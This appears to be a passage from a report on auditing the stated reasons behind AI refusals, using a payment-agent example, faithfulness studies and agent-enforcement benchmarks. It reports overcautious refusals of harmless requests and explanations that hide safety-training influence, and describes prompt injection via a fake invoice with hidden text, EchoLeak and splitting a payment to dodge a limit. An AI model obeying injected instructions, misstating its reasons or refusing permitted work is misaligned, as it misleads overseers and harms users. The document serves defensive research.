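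5. Faithfulness is the correlation between the causal effects and the rates of mention. It is 1 when the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative when they mostly mention the wrong ones.

On questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were so few questions. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-4o on the social bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

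In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to choose who is "generally incompetent" or answer "undetermined". All three models nearly always declined to choose, which comes close to a refusal.

| Concept | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: rate of mention | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: rate of mention |
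|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| What they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

The GPT models' stated reason was that the question was ambiguous, which was true. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models often picked the man who asked for help, even though the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered caution learned in safety training, and the explanations left this out. In a similar question about who was trying to buy drugs, GPT-4o chose one of the two people 8% of the time when the question included their race and gender, and 95% of the time when it didn't.

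Explanations can also cite reasons that seem to have had little effect. On the drugs question, 54% of Claude's explanations gave the people's identities as a reason for not choosing, but removing the identities barely changed its answers. The explanations may be unfaithful, or Claude may have had other grounds that were sufficient on their own (overdetermination). Changing one concept at a time can't distinguish these possibilities. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several together.

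A single score can hide a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question because its explanations correctly mentioned what the men were doing, although they almost never mentioned the men's wealth. An auditor should therefore check the individual reasons as well as the score.

### Whether explanations help predict decisions

Explanations do better on tests of whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. If the guard reports the supplier as its reason for refusing the $4,800 payment, an observer should expect it to refuse a $200 payment to the same supplier.

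*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no predictions about heart disease, income and similar matters, and chose between outcomes in moral dilemmas. None of the tasks involved refusing a request. Five other models predicted each model's answer to a related case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features.

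They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the result is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%, and explanations raised accuracy for every model. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

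But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues take their cases from real datasets, which avoids some odd combinations that automatic rewriting produces. They criticize *Walk the Talk?* for producing such combinations and for changing only one concept at a time. The weakness of their own measure is that a reason can predict decisions without causing them. If every unapproved supplier were overseas and the guard objected to overseas payments, "the supplier isn't approved" would predict its refusals very well. The auditor would discover that this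 wasn't the cause only by testing a payment to an approved overseas supplier.

### When a reasoning model decides to refuse

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so an auditor can test whether the decision depends on the written reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) ran this test on actual refusals in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They gave four open models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate chains of reasoning, then five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

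Fixing the chain of reasoning substantially reduced the variation in answers from all four models. If the models had decided before they started reasoning, answers from the same chain would have varied as much as answers from different chains. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether it refused.

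To find where the decision formed, the researchers selected prompts on which different chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, the first sentence often settled the outcome.

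One prompt was a request for help with identity theft and stolen credit cards. The smaller model complied when its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", with an average score of 0.98 over 15 attempts. It refused every time its reasoning began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Neither opening gives a reason for or against helping.

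This casts doubt on the later reasoning as the cause of the refusal, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect. The opening might reliably lead to reasoning about the harm to victims, which might then cause the refusal. To test a particular reason, an auditor could compare continuations that mention it with continuations from the same point that don't. If the model refuses equally often in both, the reason probably made little difference. The prompts in this part of the study were deliberately unusual, so the results don't show how often a first sentence decides the outcome.

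### How far to trust a stated reason

A sceptic can point out that guards cite the right rule without depending on it, chat models leave out the influence of their safety training, and some reasoning models decide to refuse before they give any reason. The chat models' omission, reported in *Walk the Talk?*, is especially relevant to refusals because it appeared when the models declined to choose.

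On a favorable reading, faithfulness varies with the task and the method, and is sometimes high. On five bias questions that had a clear factual answer, all three models in Matton and colleagues' study scored about 0.95. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, it responded more to the removal of rules and was more consistent when their order changed. It also took about 31 times as long on DynaBench, at 7 seconds per example instead of 0.23, which is a drawback for a guard that has to check every payment.

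There is little direct evidence from refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied refusals by chat models but didn't test whether the stated reasons were faithful. The rule-removal studies tested guards' verdicts, which would cause refusals in a working system. The other studies tested memes, exam questions, predictions and dilemmas. Checking a payment against a clear limit and a list of approved suppliers is probably more like answering the factual questions than the ambiguous ones, so the stated reasons for blocking it may be fairly reliable. When a model refuses to discuss a sensitive subject, it is more likely to be influenced by factors it doesn't mention.

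The company can test its own guard instead of relying on these analogies. For 100 refused actions that each break three rules, it would run the guard with five versions of the policy: the original, one without the three broken rules, and three that each restore a different one of those rules. Running each version ten times per action would produce 5,000 verdicts. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured on one graphics processor, this would take about 20 minutes with Qwen3-4B, or just under ten hours if the model reasons before each verdict.

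## Investigating an incident from refusal records

Suppose that a week after the software refuses the $4,800 payment, the company learns that the supplier doesn't exist. Someone had emailed a fake invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to pay it at once. The company lost no money, so this was a near miss. The only log entry for the event is "recipient not approved".

An investigator might conclude from that entry that the list of approved recipients worked and that nothing needs to change. But a bookkeeper who saw a refused invoice could easily have added the supplier to the list, and the entry doesn't show what would have happened then.

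### From the log entry to the causes

The investigator can find out in seven steps:

1. Reconstruct the action, both as the agent proposed it and as the checks received it, along with the email that prompted it.
2. Reconstruct the rules in force at the time, including the policy version, the recipient list and any approvals that existed then.
3. Rerun every check on the reconstructed payment without sending any money.
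4. Mark the checks that didn't run at the time and those that can't run now.
5. Find out which failed checks would each have been enough to stop the payment without the others.
6. Find out why each check failed, and only then assign causes and choose repairs.
7. Rerun the payment with the proposed repairs before they go live.

Reconstructing an incident depends on which records the company kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, the exact versions and settings, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Companies may keep such records only for a limited time. When the paper was written, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. An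 investigator who starts late may have the record of the refusal but not the conversation that led to it.

It is usually easy to tell which failures were enough to block the action if a rule engine refused it, although some checks only warn. If a guard model refused it, the auditor needs to run the tests described earlier, restoring one broken rule at a time.

Suppose the rerun of the $4,800 payment gives these results:

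| Check | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Failed | Nobody has ever approved this supplier |
| Limit | Failed | The limit should be $10,000, but someone typed $1,000 |
| Sign-off | Failed | A manager approved the invoice in a large batch, but a software bug filed the approval under another task |
| Duplicate invoice | Can't run | The agent gave no invoice number |

Any one of three checks would have stopped the payment, but only the recipient check would have stopped it for a good reason.

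These results show why the payment didn't go through, but not why the agent tried to make it. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (how developers built the agent), contextual factors (its inputs and surroundings) and cognitive errors (flaws in how it observes, understands, decides or acts). For the fake invoice, these would be software that passed hidden text to the agent, the email itself, and the agent's failure to tell an invoice from an instruction.

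In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data because the surrounding software neither filtered the email's hidden instructions nor caught the harmful output. The public advisories left out the details an outsider would need to establish why the model complied.

### Repairs that remove a barrier

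The company has good reasons to correct the limit and fix the bug, since both also block genuine payments. An employee who hasn't heard about the fraud also has a reason to approve the supplier, because the missing approval is the problem recorded in the log. Different people might make these changes weeks apart.

| Repairs so far | Checks that would still stop the payment |
|---|---|
| None | Recipient, limit, sign-off |
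| Supplier approved | Limit, sign-off |
| Supplier approved, limit corrected | Sign-off |
| Supplier approved, limit corrected, bug fixed | None |

Approving the supplier exposes the other two failures, as in the bookkeeper's earlier retries. Each fix looks reasonable to the person who makes it, but if employees clear those failures as well, the next attempt will send $4,800 to the fraudster.

Even the right repairs leave the company less protected against this payment. If it keeps the supplier off the list but corrects the limit and fixes the bug, only the recipient check would still block the payment, and the money would go out if someone added the supplier by mistake. The company could find this out by rerunning the old payment with the new settings. It could then also refuse any payment without an invoice number and require a phone call before anyone adds a supplier to the list.

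### Counting the barriers that were left

A barrier is anything that can keep an event from ending in harm. Aviation authorities in the EU count barriers to judge how serious a near miss was. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), they rate an event by the worst accident it was likely to lead to and how close it came to that accident, whatever the actual outcome. In aviation, a failed barrier is one that wouldn't have prevented the accident, so a check that blocks a payment is a working barrier, even though the payment fails the check.

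The analyst first identifies the "stopping barrier", which kept the event from becoming an accident, and then assesses the barriers that remained behind it. The regulation lists eight barriers with weights from 1 to 5. The analyst adds the weights of the stopping barrier and the remaining barriers, and a lower total means a closer call.

Suppose a pilot notices another aircraft and turns away, avoiding a collision that could have killed more than 100 people. If the warning system, a late recovery and the last protections all remained, the weights add up to 7 and the event is an elevated risk, with a value of 100 on the regulation's numerical scale. If the warning system was broken, the weights add up to 4 and the event is a high risk, with a value of 10,000. The pilot's vigilance is the stopping barrier in both cases, so a record of only the stopping barrier would be the same for both.

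The analyst also marks whether each barrier is known or only assumed to have remained. Known and assumed barriers count equally towards the total, so a wrong assumption about the warning system would change the value by a factor of 100. Someone investigating a refused payment needs fewer assumptions because they can rerun most checks.

By the same reasoning, an action refused for only one reason came closer to going through than one refused for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose each payment check is down 1% of the time. A bad payment that only one check would stop has a 1 in 100 chance of going through. If three checks would each stop it and they go down independently, the chance is 1 in a million.

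But checks often don't fail independently. If a tenth of each check's downtime comes from an outage they all share, the chance that all three are down at once rises to about 1 in 1,000. Nuclear safety has rules for this problem. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), from the International Atomic Energy Agency, covers events that harmed nobody but weakened the layers of protection. Its rating method for some facilities includes counting the safety layers, and for reactors it treats common-cause failures as an additional factor. For payments, an investigator should ask whether two checks read the same supplier database before counting them as two barriers.

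An action blocked for only one reason was a close call, but not every close call is serious. The signed $200 payment was blocked only because the supplier was unapproved, and if the supplier was genuine, paying it would have done little harm. An overseer with limited time should start with actions that were blocked for only one reason and could have caused serious harm. The overseer can't identify these from a log that records one reason per refusal, because it doesn't show whether other reasons applied.

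### Thirty-five refusals and a check that never ran

A long record of successful blocks can make every check in a system look reliable, including those that did nothing. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the checks that worked from those that did nothing unusually clearly. Wang tested software that authorizes agents' actions on scripted bank transfers from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks and attacks. Seven attack plans, each tried under five users' policies, gave 35 cases. Without the software, all 35 met the benchmark's criteria for a successful attack, making 45 transfers in total. With the software, none of the transfers went through.

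The recipient check refused all 35 attacks, and the money-limit check never ran. All seven plans sent money to the same attacker's account, which was outside every user's policy, so, as Wang notes, a simple list of permitted recipients would explain the whole result. The 35 refusals are therefore no evidence that the money limit works, because the software would have refused every attack without that check.

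Wang tested the money limit separately, with five transfers of 10,001 against a general ceiling of 10,000. The check refused all five in both versions of the software that Wang ran. The transfers also exceeded lower limits for the individual recipients, so the test can't show that either limit works without the other. Five tests are also very few, since a check that missed 45% of excessive transfers at random would still refuse all five about one time in 20.

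The payment company could make the same mistake by counting refusals recorded under "recipient" as evidence that its spending limit works. To test the limit, it needs a payment that only the limit should stop, such as $12,000 to an approved supplier with a valid signature and invoice number.

### The dispute over root causes

Investigators often have to report a root cause. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" after serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU hadn't described how to do one.

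Hospitals have used root cause analysis for decades, with mixed results. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) object to the name because it implies that an incident has one cause or a few. They argue that techniques such as timelines and the "five whys" (asking why repeatedly) encourage a simple linear story when several factors interacted.

Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital patient who received the wrong lens during cataract surgery. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double-check had failed. The hospital introduced a protocol that emphasized the surgeon's responsibility for selecting the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. The hospital had mostly asked people to be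 more careful, which Peerally and colleagues consider a common and weak kind of repair. They also warn of "risk migration", in which a measure against one risk creates another, as correcting the spending limit could do.

Other critics make similar points. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US health agency, uses the "Swiss cheese" model, in which harm occurs when holes in several layers of protection line up. Calling some of the holes "causes" can overemphasize them and obscure how the layers relate. In mental health care, *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* (2025) finds that root cause analysis still dominates the literature but is criticized mainly for oversimplifying causation.

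The criticism applies better to how people use root cause analysis than to the method itself. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* (2025), a study of long-term care, describes the method as assuming that several causes add up. Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016) accepts most of the pitfalls in Peerally and colleagues' review but still considers the method probably the most important learning tool for an organization with a good safety culture. Investigators can also combine it with a count of barriers. The US Department of Energy (2024) lists barrier analysis as one of four commonly used causal analysis methods.

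Naming a primary cause can also be practical, because a company can't repair everything at once. Peerally and colleagues themselves criticize organizations that fail to prioritize. Naming one is reasonable if the investigator has already found the other causes and presents it as the first thing to repair, without implying that it alone caused the incident. For the fake invoice, the company should probably first repair the way employees approve suppliers, because the recipient check is the only barrier that stopped the payment for a good reason. Correcting the limit and fixing the bug will remove the accidental barriers, so those repairs are less risky once supplier approval has been repaired.

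### A fixed order for repairs

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, turn this kind of prioritizing into a fixed procedure. Their software combines the recorded events of an agent's run with a policy written beforehand. It doesn't use a language model, so anyone with the same records and policy gets the same diagnosis. If the agent attempted or completed a forbidden action, the software examines six layers of defense in this order:

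1. Control over the agent's tools and privileges
2. Checks on its actions and outputs
3. Checks on direct requests
4. Separation of untrusted content from instructions
5. Protection of the agent's memory
6. Human confirmation and monitoring

The software counts a layer as weak only if the layer applied to the action and failed to stop it, and the records contain the required evidence. It names the first two weak layers as the primary and secondary layers to repair. If the evidence doesn't support any layer, the software names none and reports that the trace is insufficient.

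In one example, an agent followed an untrusted request to write to a protected file. Its policy permitted writing to other files, so access to the tool wasn't the problem. The software named the action check as the primary layer because nothing had blocked the write, and named the request check as the secondary layer. Ying and colleagues say this ranking gives the order of precedence for repairs and doesn't imply that the primary layer is the most likely cause. The ordering also leaves a third weak layer out of the final ranking.

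They compared the software's diagnoses with labels that people had assigned without seeing them:

| Measure | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entire diagnosis correct and supported by the required evidence | 120 | 85.8% |
| The same measure for a language model with the same records | 120 | 68.3% |
| Correct control named for a blocked action | 20 | 95% |
| Weak layers correctly identified (macro-F1) | 30 | 0.83 |

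About 3.6% of the software's claims lacked support in the records. The result for weak layers is the most relevant to repairs but the least certain, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.93. The evaluation didn't test whether repairing the primary layer would prevent the next attack.

AgentTriage is less useful for refusals. If a control blocks a forbidden action, the software names that control and doesn't assess the six layers. It would report the $4,800 payment as a success for the recipient check and leave out the mistyped limit and the misfiled approval. Each diagnosis also covers only one action, normally the latest one with a recorded result. If an agent wrote to a forbidden file and then ran a forbidden command, the diagnosis would cover only the command. An investigator should therefore examine each action separately.

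One of AgentTriage's rules would be useful for near misses, though. When a forbidden action fails without a control blocking it, AgentTriage records an attempted attack but does not count the failure as a success for the defenses. An investigator could treat the mistyped limit the same way, because it stopped the fake invoice only because the number was wrong.

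## Using refusals as training data and feedback

Most refusal records never reach an investigator, but software may still use them. A company might train a classifier on a year of logged refusals to screen payments before they reach the payment software. Its agents receive a stated reason with each refusal and may try again seconds later. In both cases, no one checks whether the stated reason is the only one.

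### What a classifier learns from one reported reason

Suppose the company trains a classifier on the 1,000 refusals from the earlier example, with one logged reason for each. The classifier looks at a payment and outputs three probabilities, one per check. For check C, the sign-off, training compares the output *p* with a label *z*, which is 1 if the log has C as the reason and 0 if it doesn't. The usual penalty for a wrong output is the cross-entropy:

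−[*z* log *p* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)]

A payment with a valid sign-off correctly gets a 0 for "missing sign-off", but a payment with no sign-off also gets a 0 if the log lists a different reason for blocking it.

For a group of payments that look alike to the classifier, the average penalty is −[*r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)], where *r* is the share logged under C. Its slope with respect to *p* is (*p* − *r*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero only when *p* = *r*. Training therefore moves the output towards the chance that a payment is logged under C, regardless of the chance that C applies.

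If the checks run in the order A, B, C, the log has 50 entries under C, although 300 payments lacked a sign-off. A classifier trained on this log would put the chance of a missing sign-off at 5% instead of 30% if its inputs didn't distinguish the refused payments from one another. If its inputs did distinguish the combinations of failed checks, it would learn to predict that the sign-off was present whenever A or B failed, and would be confidently wrong about 250 of the 300 payments.

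Testing this second classifier on new entries from the same log wouldn't reveal the problem, because the classifier would match every entry and still fail to detect five out of six missing sign-offs. The error would show up when the rules change. Suppose the company drops its list of approved recipients and starts ignoring the classifier's output for A. The payment software would still refuse 450 of the 750 payments that fail A, but the classifier would pass all 750.

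A weaker classifier can be easier to fix. Suppose it can detect a missing sign-off but can't tell whether the payment also fails A or B. It would give every payment without a sign-off a probability of 50/300, or 17%. That is below the usual cutoff of 50%, so it would flag none of them, but multiplying its outputs by six would correct this. The same correction wouldn't work for the stronger classifier, because it outputs zero for most of these payments.

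### Working around the missing labels

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from a single positive label. If the reasons come from a rule engine, the best solution is to rerun every check and train on the full results. The workarounds below are for cases where the reasons are expensive to collect again, such as when they come from human moderators.

One workaround is to leave unreported reasons out of the penalty. If the company leaves out all of them, only the 1s remain, and the classifier can minimise its penalty by answering yes to everything. It needs some reliable 0s as well. A stop-at-first log provides them if the order of the checks is known:

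| Log entry | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused under A | Failed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Refused under B | Passed | Failed | Unknown |
| Refused under C | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Approved | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The company can then train only on the known results. For check C, those are the 50 logged failures and the 9,000 approved payments, all of which passed A and B. This works well if a missing sign-off looks the same in every payment, but badly if the classifier has to rely on indirect clues, because only 0.6% of the payments that passed A and B lacked a sign-off, compared with 27% of those that failed A.

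Another workaround keeps the doubtful 0s but gives them a smaller weight *w*. The output then settles at *r* ÷ (*r* + *w*(1 − *r*)). For the classifier that can't tell payments apart, a weight of about 0.12 would raise the output for C from 5% to the correct 30%. Check B would need a weight of about 0.20, and the company can't work out either weight without knowing the true failure rates. A more serious limit is that if *r* is zero, the output is zero for any positive weight, so down-weighting doesn't help a classifier that has learned to tell the combinations apart.

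A third option uses the expected number of reasons per refusal, which is 1.6 in the example. The company trains on the reported reasons and adds a penalty when the classifier's three outputs don't sum to 1.6 on average. This stops the classifier from answering yes to everything. However, 600 reasons are missing from the log (350 under B and 250 under C), and a classifier that assigned all 600 to B would avoid the penalty equally well. Separate targets for each check would be better.

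The obvious source for either kind of target is a random sample of refusals with every check rerun. With 200 refusals, the margin of error for the average of 1.6 is about 0.09. The sample is also valuable as training data because it would contain about 60 payments without a sign-off, more than the 50 recorded under C in the whole log. The log would mask the missing sign-off in about 50 of those 60.

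If the company can afford only one fully labelled sample, it should probably keep part of it for testing. The labels from a classifier trained with any of these workarounds will differ from the log more often than those from a classifier that copies the log, so a test against the log would give the wrong classifier the higher score.

### A guard trained to cite every broken rule

The LPG guard, built by Li and colleagues, is trained on sets of reasons. Each training record has a list of rules, a text to judge, a verdict and the numbers of all the rules the text is known to break. If a text breaks rules 2 and 5, the guard should answer "unsafe, policy 2, 5".

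1. A larger model receives the correct verdict and rule numbers, and writes an analysis of what the user wants and which rules are relevant.
2. LPG learns to replace this analysis with ten internal steps that produce no text. Four are for the user's intent and six are for the rules.
3. Training pushes LPG's internal state just before the verdict towards the state that follows the full written analysis.
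4. LPG then writes only the verdict and the rule numbers.

LPG is about 11 times as fast as a model of the same size that reasons in words, because it skips the written analysis. It still cites rules, so an operator can see which rule a refusal is supposed to be based on.

Few training records are labelled with more than one broken rule, and some may contain false 0s like those in the payment log. For many records, the researchers drew four to ten rules at random from a larger set, always including the ones the text was known to break. The target answer marks the others as unbroken. If the text also breaks one of these but no annotator recorded it, LPG learns that the text doesn't break it. This seems most likely for the records from GuardSet-X, a dataset that originally paired each text with a single rule.

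Li and colleagues argue that citing rule numbers prevents vague judgments and gives the guard more to learn from than a bare verdict. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training one version that gives only the verdict and another that cites only the first broken rule. Their ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to measure its effect, cover other parts of the training. Removing the step that matches LPG's internal state just before the verdict lowered accuracy on GuardSet-X by nearly 20 points.

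Another ablation gives weak evidence about whether citing rules helps. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG scored 72.2%, or 68.1% without its ten internal steps. DynaGuard-4B, an existing guard, scored 59.5%, so LPG kept most of its lead without those steps. The remaining lead could come from citing rules, but it could also come from LPG's training data, which included shuffled lists of rules.

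The main results also measure only whether the verdict is right, so a guard that always found one broken rule and missed the second would score perfectly. LPG's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that it finds every reason, and the earlier rule-swapping test raises some doubt about whether its verdicts depend on the rules it cites.

### Training on reasons without the refusal

Chat models learn to refuse partly from written examples, which usually combine a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" with an explanation. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two. They had a language model rewrite 256 responses to harmful requests in several ways, then trained four small models on each version along with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

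They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. One model trained on the usual format refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The same model trained on explanations alone gave the instructions, but it still wouldn't help someone blow up a house. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with two test sets in each column:

| What the training responses contain | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
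|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Explanation only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Explanation in generic terms | 66%, 60% | 3%, 2% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |

The stock sentence seems to cause most of the harm. Kim and Kim think it teaches models to react to alarming words instead of what the user wants. Moving it to the end of the response also helped, raising the values in the first column to 60% and 54%.

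In the last two rows, which are more relevant to refusal records, "Counterfeiting money is illegal" was a better training example than "this kind of behavior is illegal", although both give the same reason. By analogy, a company that trains a model on its refusals should prefer "supplier 77 is not on the approved list" to "payment breaks policy".

However, Mistral-7B, another of the models, answered 0% of the harmful requests in one test set when trained on the usual format, 6% when trained on explanations only, and 8% when those explanations named the request. Kim and Kim consider safety comparable overall, and the models trained on explanations alone resisted jailbreaks about as well as those trained on the usual format. A company that blocks dangerous requests might still not accept the increase.

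The experiment varied how specific the explanations were but not how many reasons they contained. Suppose someone asks a model to write a phishing email that also reveals a stranger's address. If the training example explains only the fraud, the model might learn that revealing the address is fine, or it might learn nothing about addresses. Neither this experiment nor the work on LPG can show which would happen.

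### How many times an agent has to try

An agent can use a reason for refusal as soon as it receives one. Suppose that every refused payment in the example is genuine, and that the agent can fix any problem it knows about and retries until the payment goes through. If the software reports one reason at a time, the agent gets one refusal for each failed check, an average of 1.6 per payment, compared with one per payment if the software reports every reason at once.

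The 1,000 payments produce 1,600 refusals if the system reports one reason at a time, and 1,000 if it reports the full list. The full list saves nothing for the half of the payments that have only one reason. It saves one refusal for each of 400 payments and two for each of the other 100. The order of the checks doesn't change these totals, because the agent has to fix every failure.

The difference is larger if the company limits retries. If it allows one retry, agents that learn one reason at a time would complete only the 500 payments blocked for a single reason, while agents given the full list would complete all 1,000.

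Repairs don't always work. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, the average rises to 2 refusals per payment when the software reports one reason at a time and about 1.4 when it reports the full list, assuming the agent works on every listed problem before it retries. Repairs can also undo each other. If the software reports the missing sign-off first, a manager might approve the payment to supplier 77 before the agent learns that it has to use a different supplier and needs a new approval. An agent with the full list could find the right supplier before asking for approval.

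Retries can also reveal masked reasons, as long as the log links them to the same task. If agents repair one failure at a time and never give up, the log will contain 750 entries under A, 550 under B and 300 under C, which are the true totals. Some reasons stay masked when agents give up early or repeat the same action without fixing anything, which the coding agents in *Permission Denied* often seemed to do.

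### What agents do after a refusal

Agents often finish their task despite a refusal. FORGE, the customer-service monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, sends a message with each refusal that can include the problem and a suggested fix. Agents completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline trials with a blocked call (76%) and in 108 of the 131 such retail trials (82%).

These rates don't show that the agents used the feedback. In 42 of the blocked airline calls, the agent tried to cancel a booking that wasn't eligible for cancellation. The benchmark grades airline tasks partly on the final state of the database, so an agent that ignored the feedback could still pass such a task because FORGE had stopped the cancellation.

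The researchers also ran the same tasks without FORGE. On the combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked something, the success rate rose from 39% without it to 70% with it for airline tasks, and from 74% to 82% for retail tasks. This is good evidence that enforcement helped, but every blocked action came with an explanation, so the separate effect of the feedback is unknown.

A full list of reasons might not have helped much in these trials. FORGE blocked 246 calls, and the counts for the five main violation categories add up to 269. If those categories cover every blocked call, at most 23 calls (9%) fell into more than one. Some calls may have had two problems within the same category, but overlap seems much rarer than in the payment example.

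Whether an agent can fix a refused action may matter more than how many reasons it receives. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, an older model, on the simulated tasks in AgentDojo under two policies. The strict policy blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. The flexible policy checked where details such as the recipient had come from, so an agent could still act on details the user had supplied. In runs without an attack, agents completed 36 of 151 tasks after a refusal under the flexible policy (24%), but only 10 of 287 under the strict one (3%). The comparison is rough because the policies refused different actions, but it's hard to see how even a perfect explanation would help an agent under the strict policy, since the agent can't undo having read a document.

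FORGE's messages can also leave out a reason. In one demonstration, the policy required a coding agent to run both a security analysis and a search for leaked passwords before publishing its changes. The agent had done neither, but the message quoted in the paper mentions only the security analysis. The agent ran both checks before trying again, so the omission didn't lead to a second refusal, but it would have if the agent had done only what the message said.

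Some agents just repeat the refused action. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested 14 models in a simulated bank by replaying 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public hacking contest. At the contest's hardest level, the policy allowed no payments. With the policy enforced, the models requested a payment in 4,960 runs, and those runs produced 9,385 refused calls, an average of 1.9 per run.

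The models may have repeated refused calls at this level because their instructions told them to call the payment tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. In some runs the attacker also sent further messages, so a repeated call may have been a response to the attacker rather than to the refusal. At the three levels that allowed some payments, the 172 runs with a refusal had only 187 refused calls, or 1.1 per run.

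The reasons for those 187 refusals were a forbidden recipient (148), an invalid amount (17), an exceeded limit (13) and a missing audit code (9). The counts add up to 187, so each refused call seems to have only one reported reason, which may hide others.

Uchibeke, who founded the company that makes the software under test, compared models with and without the payment check. Requests for payment were about equally common in both conditions. He points out that a refusal can change what a model does next. The study describes how models behaved after a refusal, but it didn't vary the reasons they received, so it doesn't show whether better feedback would have changed that behavior.

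### When the reason is wrong

Of these studies, only *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that received different reasons. It introduces a guard for household robots that examines a picture and a planned action, decides whether the action is dangerous, and gives two reasons: a broad type of risk, such as fire or electricity, and a description of the specific hazard.

In one simulated task, a robot is about to wipe a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it. The correct risk type is electrical, the hazard is the blender in the sink, and the right response is to move the blender first. The researchers collected several guards' outputs for dangerous steps like this one and passed them to three models that choose a robot's next action. They then counted how often the chosen action matched a fix that a person had written.

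| What the guard got right | Actions that matched the fix |
|---|---|
| Risk type and hazard | 90.4% |
| Hazard only | 78.5% |
| Risk type only | 58.6% |
| Neither | 28.4% |

Naming the wrong hazard did more harm than naming the wrong risk type. A robot told that the blender in the sink is a slipping risk can still move the blender, but if it is told that the kettle is an electrical risk, it will probably move the kettle instead. A misattributed refusal causes the same problem for an agent. If the log lists the $4,800 payment as over the limit when the real problem is the supplier, the agent may lower the amount and be refused again.

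The effect may be smaller than the table shows, because Choi and colleagues sorted the steps by whether the guard happened to be right instead of assigning correct and incorrect reasons at random. A blender in plain view is easier for the guard to identify and easier for the robot to deal with, so part of the gap may come from easy scenes. The guards named the correct hazard in at most 36% of cases on this benchmark, so it is more likely that the cases they got right were unusually easy. Giving the same robot correct and incorrect reasons for the same scene would remove this problem.

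The table also measures the effect of giving a wrong reason, not of leaving out a second one, because each dangerous step had only one annotated hazard.

To measure how reporting only one reason affects whether payments are completed, the payment company could randomly assign each task to get either one reason per refusal or all of them, and keep that assignment through every retry. Refusals with only one reason would produce the same message in both groups, so only refusals with more than one reason would help measure the effect. If the full list raised the share of completed payments from 70% to 80%, the company would need about 290 such refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate in the example, that means about 1,160 refused payments in total. The company should count a payment as completed only if the agent fixed the problems properly, because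 an agent could also get around the $1,000 limit by splitting $4,800 into five payments of $960.

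## Checking stated reasons against moderation records and appeals

The payment company can rerun its refusals because it owns the software and keeps a record of every payment. Someone checking a social media platform's reasons can't do that, but the European Union makes platforms publish a reason for each restriction on a user's content. Users can also appeal, and the reviewer may find that the platform cited the wrong rule.

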